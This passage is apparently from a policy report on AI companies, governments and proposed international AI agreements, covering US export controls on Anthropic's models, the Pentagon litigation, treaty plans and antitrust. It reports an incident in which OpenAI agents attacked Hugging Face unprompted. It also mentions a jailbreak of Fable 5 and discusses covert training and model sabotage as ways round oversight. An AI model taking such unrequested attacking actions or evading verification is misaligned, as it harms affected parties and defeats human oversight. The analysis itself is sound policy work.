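Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and owns much of the hardware that Anthropic rents.

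Anthropic objected that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop all new releases. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The complaint about process is strong, since officials had given Anthropic their evidence only verbally. The technical complaint is harder to judge because most of the public account comes from Anthropic.

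On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials could check a short list of users. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

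Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It is less clear what the company changed. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Congress had passed no law requiring such approval. Parliament extracted concessions from the East India Company when the company needed a loan or a new charter, whereas the Commerce Department created the need itself by taking away a product and then negotiating over its return.

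In the second half of June, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the effect of the government's order to Anthropic.

### The legal basis

Anthropic's statement mentions "national security authorities" without naming a law. The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can send a single company a letter requiring a license for a particular export, as it did with Nvidia's best AI chips in 2022. The Next Web's report that the department dropped a "licence requirement" fits this explanation.

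The order reached employees in San Francisco because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warned that a customer might be unknowingly using such a model through a sales tool or an automated agent that sends requests to it.

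Anthropic might have had a legal argument against the order. Its customers receive answers from the model but never obtain the weights, and in 2009 the department had advised that selling remote computing capacity was not in itself an export. But the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison. Ignoring the order while seeking a court ruling would have put Anthropic's executives at risk of prosecution. The company complied, objected in public and negotiated.

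### The reaction of allies

The order made no exception for allies, so a Canadian hospital lost access on the same terms as a Chinese laboratory. At the G7 meeting five days later, President Macron of France called it a "good thing" that Washington recognized the dangers of frontier models, but criticized the order as "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He wanted the allies' security agencies to work together directly. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could be left "extremely vulnerable" if they lost access. Earlier that month, the European Commission had announced plans to strengthen Europe's own AI industry.

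Their worry would apply to a settlement in which a group of countries accepted limits on their own AI development in return for guaranteed access to an American company's models. If only the company signed the guarantee, the Commerce Department could quickly override it, and the company could probably avoid liability by showing that its own government had made it illegal to provide access. The countries would therefore also need the United States to promise to restrict its use of export controls, which it regards as a matter of national security.

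### What the Pentagon wanted

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over what the military could do with a model it already used. Most of the facts here come from Judge Rita Lin's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

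That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not foreseen the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions.

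Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are in tension, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

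Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, though the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, observed that the administration had apparently dropped the threat of compulsory production in favor of the ban.

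The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could alter the model or try to disable it during military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

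### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It won in California in August and lost in Washington in September.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law that grew out of a 2010 proposal | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
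| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a hearing first | A chance to respond afterward was enough |
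| Result | The designation, the contractor boycott and the ban across federal agencies are unlawful | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain stands |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagreed more seriously over motive. Judge Lin pointed to Michael's friendly email and the speed of the decision as signs that the security concern was a pretext, but the majority in Washington accepted the concern as real.

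By then the Pentagon had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. The evidence showed that a delivered model does not change and that the company cannot access it. The government therefore based its case on future versions, which Anthropic would have to train. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would always depend on what the company put into the next version.

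Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to cover secret subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing limits on its product. She also warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. Contractors can use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it.

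### What a company can refuse

An American AI company can refuse to sell on the government's terms, and both courts accepted that the Pentagon can then buy from somebody else. The disagreement is over what more the government may do. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The appeals court called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" when it declined in April to suspend the designation. Anthropic had many other customers, but a company that sold mainly to the military could hardly have kept refusing.

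The government's need for the technology also limited the damage. In April Anthropic briefed officials on an early version of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it. Amodei signed the White House Accord alongside the president four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, while he was still fighting the president's ban.

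A company has much less room to refuse an export order than a government contract, because disobeying the order is a crime and a foreign customer cannot authorize it. Anthropic held out for months over the Pentagon's contract but obeyed the Commerce Department within hours.

### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX had more freedom in 2022, when its satellite internet service, Starlink, became part of Ukraine's war effort before the Pentagon had a contract governing its use there. Two days after Russia invaded, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for the service, and within hours Musk replied that it was active. Several governments helped pay for terminals, and Ukrainian troops came to rely on them to communicate and fly drones.

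That September Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Musk refused, and later said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had turned coverage off during the attack, then corrected this to say coverage had never been on in Crimea. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. The Pentagon announced a contract for the service in June 2023 and kept the terms secret.

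Bremmer uses the Crimea decision as evidence that a company can act like a sovereign, but Musk refused a request from Ukraine, which had no authority over SpaceX. He said in 2023 that he would have switched the coverage on if President Biden had ordered it, and there is no public record of such an order. The American government may have had the power to decide and left the decision to Musk. That still gave him a great deal of influence, because an attack planned for one night leaves officials too little time to decide whether to overrule a supplier.

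SpaceX could also choose which areas to serve because it operated the network itself, whereas Anthropic had given the Pentagon a copy of its model and had only a contract to rely on. Governments that want an AI company's help in an emergency would therefore do well to ask for a copy they can run themselves. If the company insists on keeping the weights, governments need to agree with it in advance on who may suspend the service and how quickly a suspension can be reversed.

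### China's hold on its companies

A Chinese company would find it hard to resist its government the way Anthropic did. A 2017 law requires organizations to support and assist national intelligence work. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The state also has a stake in some companies. In 2021, a state-backed fund bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and obtained one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

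Chinese executives also know what happened to Ant Group, a payments company founded by Jack Ma. In October 2020 Ma publicly criticized financial regulators. Less than two weeks later they halted Ant's stock market listing, which was to raise more than $34 billion. Ma could not ask an independent court, as Amodei did, to decide whether the government was punishing him for his speech.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It therefore would not restrict the kind of access that the American order blocked in June. It also exempts technology that is already public, which the government could not recall.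 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

Under these rules, a Chinese developer that wanted to place a restricted model in an international laboratory would need Beijing's permission. In a separate negotiation, it could offer little that the state had not already approved. Chinese companies can still sign documents abroad, as Zhipu did with the safety commitments in Seoul, but other governments should probably assume that Beijing tolerates any important promise.

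This makes China simpler to negotiate with, since one government can speak for all its developers. But it does not make China legally responsible for everything they do, because general influence over a company falls short of the effective control that the International Court of Justice required in 1986. Beijing could call a forbidden training run a private act unless the agreement ruled out that defense. It might also miss such a run, because its officials, like American ones, depend on a developer's engineers.

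### Stopping a company and keeping it at work

The officials who wrote the June order did not need to understand the model or send anyone to a data center. Anthropic's own staff switched the model off, and anyone with an account could confirm that it was gone. A ban on training would be harder to check, because a company trains its models out of public view. Even with the June order, outsiders could not see whether foreign employees had stopped using the models inside the company.

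Forcing a company to keep working is a different problem. If the Pentagon had forced Anthropic to supply Claude for any lawful use, it could have kept running the version it had, but it would have needed the company's researchers to get a better one. Michael feared that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version, and he would have had more reason to fear this if its staff had been working under compulsion.

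The Pentagon tests each new model before using it. These tests might well catch crude sabotage, but they cannot show whether the researchers did their best work. The government also could not count on replacing those researchers with people from a rival company, because employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The June order barred foreign researchers from the models they had helped to build, and if it had lasted for years, many of them would have had good reason to leave.

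### Compulsory production and nationalization

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. It covers services as well as goods, and protects a company from being sued by customers whose orders it delays to comply. But the Commerce Department's rules for these orders let a company reject one if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were among its regular terms, and that a version of Claude retrained for autonomous weapons would be a new product. No court has decided either point.

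The act's penalties are also small for a company of this size. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The prison term might worry an executive, but the designation could have cost the company billions of dollars, which may help explain why the administration preferred it.

An American president would need legislation from Congress to take over a company outright. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so without legislation. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes, normally at market value. If the government took over Anthropic as a going concern, it would also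 have to deal with the company's commitments for future computing.

Congress has authorized such a takeover before. At the end of 1917 the federal government took control of the railroads under a wartime law and ran them until 1920. It guaranteed the owners an income based on their earnings in the previous three years, and most of the workforce stayed. In April 2025, Britain's Parliament passed a law in a single day that let ministers direct steel companies, to stop the Chinese owner of the Scunthorpe works from closing its blast furnaces. Workers there wanted the furnaces to keep running. Both governments were asking people to continue doing jobs they already knew.

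AI researchers would have more alternatives, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, prevents the American government from forcing them to stay. The government could offer high pay and interesting work, or leave a company in charge of the staff. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while the government owned the site. Private contractors still manage the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In an AI laboratory run this way, the government would own the weights and computers but leave hiring to people researchers might be willing to work for.

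Public ownership would also affect what other countries could demand under a settlement. If the United States turned a laboratory into a government agency, the government would be responsible for every training run there. If a contractor ran the laboratory, the government's responsibility would be open to dispute under the rules of attribution, so other countries would want the agreement to hold the United States equally responsible for the contractor's training runs.

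## Where published plans for an AI agreement place the companies

Governments have not negotiated a settlement on AI, but researchers and executives have published plans for one. The companies' role in these plans ranges from being regulated under the agreement to signing it. None of the plans makes a company a full party, able to invoke the agreement against governments and block changes to it.

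The plans also cover different periods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to slow down now, to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, wants governments to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, for decades if necessary. Forethought proposes that an international project build AI that can do nearly all human work, under interim terms that end within five years of the project's success. OpenAI's latest proposal applies to a later period, since it would limit how far superintelligence may surpass people.

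### A treaty among governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. A technical body would track chips and review training, under a council made up at first of the United States and China, each with a veto. Companies would not sign the agreement, but each government would promise not to conduct training runs above a fixed size and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so.

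The limit for training a model is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A frontier company therefore could not train new models on the same scale, though it could keep selling access to its existing ones. Articles IV to X would affect such a company most.

| Article | What a company would face |
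|---|---|
| IV, training | A ban above 10²⁴ operations. Above 10²², it must disclose its code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| V, chips | Any cluster above 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 in 2025) goes on a register and into a monitored facility within 120 days |
| VI, chip production | Monitoring from fabrication to installation, and possibly a cap on yearly output |
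| VII, chip use | Inspectors, cameras or devices on the chips. If nobody can verify what the chips are doing, the company must switch them off |
| VIII, research | Review or a ban for work on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips |
| IX, staff | Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations |
| X, whistleblowers | Employees may report violations whatever their contracts say |

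Owners of large data centers could keep their facilities and chips, but both would be supervised. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could also take chips by eminent domain, its power to seize property for public purposes, if it paid compensation. They also cite domestic precedents for the inspections, such as the two resident inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission places in every American commercial nuclear plant.

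But those inspectors work for the plant's own government. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese official could block a training run at an American laboratory. Only signatories can use the dispute procedure, so the company would have to persuade the US government to object.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give these tasks to an international agency under a council of 15 states. Under Article IX, the auditors would come from the agency instead of from the United States and China. The agency would also keep information about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would have the technical body pass everything it learns to the US and Chinese governments. A company worried about its trade secrets would much prefer the agency, but the two governments might not,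 because they would have to trust the agency's inspectors.

Both drafts try to close a gap in the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments must "prohibit and prevent" the part that takes place on its territory. That sounds stricter than a duty to take reasonable care, though a government deceived by a company would probably still dispute whether it had broken its promise.

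The draft treats the companies' know-how as something for states to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of so few people. Governments could also pay these researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

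The companies would have good reason to fight ratification. Payment for seized chips would not make up for a ban on the models that investors expect a frontier company to train next. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and that governments lack the will to adopt it. But they argue that leaders who understood the risk of extinction would act, and that governments could begin with declarations and shared information before accepting limits. MIRI's summary adds that many policies lack support until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it. This is a reasonable answer about governments, but it does not address lobbying by the companies.

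The draft is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI systems of the time did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by being run, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that progress had been much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Inspectors would now also have to check what permitted models were being used for. Companies already monitor use, for instance to catch people trying to make biological weapons, and an agency would probably have to start with their monitoring systems.

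### Companies as contractors

Forethought's plan gives companies more to do. Governments that joined the plan's AI project would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them, a limit 1,000 times higher than MIRI's. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AI for it, pay for much larger runs than they could otherwise attempt, and own the resulting models.

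Companies with a market value above $1 trillion could also join as members, buy equity and share the profits. Because the threshold is based on size rather than knowledge of AI, a phone maker might qualify when a leading AI laboratory did not.

Under the plan Forethought summarizes, the United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, the other eight founding countries 15% between them, and countries that follow the project's rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but company shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77), just over the two thirds needed for major decisions. The summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty text omits this condition.

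Unlike Comsat in Intelsat, Forethought's contractor would have no vote, but it could still gain great influence because its engineers would know the most about the models. The plan guards against this by treating the choice of contractor, the release of a model and the constraints on a model's behavior as major decisions, and by giving each founding member an encrypted part of the weights. These rules would make it hard for the contractor to take the model, but the members would still need their own experts to tell whether it had built what they asked for.

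The interim terms would weaken the contractor's position over time. Forethought defines success as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Once the project had such a system, it would need a company's researchers much less, and the members would then be negotiating the permanent terms.

Forethought calls its support for the plan tentative. It worries mainly that the arrangement would be unusual, slow and bureaucratic, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The author has become more hesitant since writing the first version, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

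### Companies as signatories

Of the published plans, "The AI Power Paradox", a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, gives companies the largest role. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was then running the AI developer Inflection. Bremmer and Suleyman argued that technology companies should take part in international summits and sign any agreements on AI, because governments neither fully understand nor control the technology. They did not want companies to have the same rights as states, which act for their citizens.

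The essay proposed three arrangements: a scientific panel like the one on climate change, an arms control process between the United States and China, and a board to contain AI crises, modeled on the body through which finance ministries and central banks coordinate financial rules. As standing institutions, they could outlast the arrival of transformative AI if their members kept updating them.

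The obvious danger of including companies is that they would write the rules, and Suleyman, who wrote the essay with Bremmer, ran a company that stood to benefit. The essay concedes that companies lack the legitimacy of a government, but argues that governance has no chance of working without them. That is a strong reason to obtain the companies' information and cooperation, but it does not show that they have to sign, since a government can get both through a license or a contract. A signature adds something only if it creates duties that somebody can enforce. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which states and companies both signed in November 2026, created no such duties.

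### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan starts with the companies. In the first step, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order.

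Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was playing a growing part in building new AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. Unlike MIRI, he does not want to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China while it negotiates with Beijing, and China would presumably bring up these restrictions in any talks.

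Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and its embedded evaluators had started work by November. Like the auditors in MIRI's plan, they work inside the company, but MIRI's auditors would come from governments and report to the council that can act on a violation. Evaluators invited by a company depend on it for continued access.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself. Amodei had compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answered that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

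In the first essay, Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. The second goes further and outlines legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of frontier AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that states should be free to go beyond a federal law in most areas and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Such a law would give the evaluators the backing Karpf found missing. The idea has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), although Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both welcomed the September essay.

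Mowshowitz agrees about the states and the lawsuits but distrusts the strategy behind the plan. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, and he thinks this also encourages them to race. Amodei writes that a leading company can push the others harder toward better practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field.

### The antitrust problem

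A company may slow its research on its own, but competitors that agree to slow down together risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. Their customers may then pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have produced. Good motives are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

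An antitrust lawsuit followed within a week of Amodei's first essay. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18 four consumers sued those companies and SpaceXAI in California, seeking an injunction and three times their losses. Scripps News also reports the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

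The complaint contains no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They may still have trouble proving an agreement, since executives can praise an idea, and even discuss it for weeks, without settling on a rate of progress. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage public statements about a slowdown, and one arranged privately would be harder for outsiders to check.

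The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thinks the leading companies want to keep challengers out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown agreed among the leading companies could preserve their lead whether or not they intended it to.

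Antitrust specialists mostly prefer remedies smaller than an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, most respondents opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Some suggested business review letters from the Justice Department, which let oil companies bargain together in 1971, or advisory opinions from the Federal Trade Commission. Another thought an organization that sets technical standards could coordinate the companies under current law. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests.

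These remedies suit shared tests and incident reports better than an agreed pace of development. A business review letter would not have stopped four consumers from suing. Even an exemption passed by Congress would apply only to American law, and the European Union has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition.

A law that set the pace of development directly would avoid most of the legal problem, because each company would be obeying the government and would need no agreement with its rivals. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for such a law. MIRI's treaty would also avoid most of the problem once governments had written its limits into domestic law. One of the Chamber's respondents favored regulation for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. Amodei's second step carries the most legal risk of all these plans. His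 turn to legislation in November reduces that risk but makes the plan depend on Congress.

### OpenAI's proposals, 2023–2026

In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed two ways to coordinate AI development, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. Major governments could set up a project that existing developers would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast the frontier advances each year. The first option resembles Forethought's plan, and the second resembles Amodei's.

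The founders also expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the largest AI projects and require audits, according to the extracts in *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*. Such an agency would regulate developers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* added that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but said the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

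In June 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, renewed the call for an international body in a memo described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI joins Anthropic in call for international AI watchdog*. Altman also put the idea to the G7 leaders that month. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. The document does not specify who would decide that such a period had begun.

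OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, is more specific about the limits. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI laboratories to agree on the limits. This would let the companies decide a question that MIRI and Forethought reserve for states, and would raise the same antitrust problem as Amodei's second step.

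In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The best answer to this in OpenAI's text is the second principle, under which a developer that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop at the threshold. How much this principle limits developers depends on who judges the demonstration and who may move the limit. Downes is probably right if the developers do both, but if governments do, the limit could become the central clause of a settlement and still apply after transformative AI arrives.

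Governments would also need a way to measure the limit. Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. An ordinary perplexity score depends on the text chosen for the test, and a developer can improve it by training the model on that text. An outside body would therefore have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test itself on the company's unreleased models.

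## How a company could break or reshape an agreement among states

A government that signs an AI agreement still has to make its companies comply. A company that wanted to escape the limits could move its work to a country outside the agreement or do it in secret. It could also persuade its home state to stop enforcing the agreement, or become so powerful that the state could no longer give it orders.

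### Moving to another country

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it "regulatory arbitrage" when companies relocate to avoid stricter rules, and says countries find this harder to prevent without coordination. The Metals Company did something similar when it sought approval to mine from the United States instead of the International Seabed Authority. An American AI company, however, would have to leave the United States to avoid its rules.

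The president could use existing law to stop a frontier AI company from leaving the United States, according to Anders Woodruff's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026), published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the company still owns them, so the government could forbid it. Smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier company would have to move millions. Under an emergency powers law, the president could also block the company's dealings with foreigners, including transfers of money and model weights. Any foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to refuse the company as a customer.

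Woodruff considers a company that wants to escape American control altogether, but a company could break an agreement without going that far. It could keep its headquarters in San Francisco and rent computing power in a country outside the agreement for the few months a training run takes. The US government could punish this, since the company's executives and bank accounts would still be within reach, but it would first have to find out.

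China has also acted against a company that left. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, had incorporated in Singapore. AESOP Academy (2026), an education site, concluded from the case that a Singapore address no longer automatically protects such companies from Chinese export and security rules. A single case does not establish a policy, but other founders have probably noticed it.

Customers can move much more easily than companies. Lawfare reports that the day after the June order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released a model that any business could download and run, and advertised it as borderless. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as free of "the risk of export controls". An agreement that bound only some countries' developers might therefore send customers to developers in other countries, and the developers losing those customers would have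 a strong argument for repeal.

Controlling chips is the best defense against a company moving to a lenient country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should get the latest chips. A company that moved would then have no way to replace its hardware. This requires the countries that control chip production to act together. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, think countries with similar interests may form clubs to harmonize their rules, but expect the high stakes to push many of them toward isolation.

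### Working in secret

A company could also stay where it is and build a forbidden model in secret. It could profit from the model without selling it or showing it to customers, because the model might be most valuable for research on its successor.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments can be confident of ruling this out if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and verified that those chips are doing something else. This test is demanding, and even a small share of missing chips could support a large training run. One percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 would be about 200,000 H100 equivalents. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The missing 1% could therefore carry out 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan, in roughly five months, and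 reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about three and a half hours. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety, but inspectors have to find far smaller clusters to enforce it.

The big companies could hardly hide a whole data center, but they could more easily hide what a registered one was doing. A cluster that served customers by day could run research agents at night, and its electricity meter would not show the difference.

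If a company secretly does work that breaks the agreement, an employee is probably the most likely person to expose it, because any sizable secret project now needs many researchers. That protection will weaken as AI does more of the research and fewer people need to know about the project.

### Whether a company can promise for its own systems

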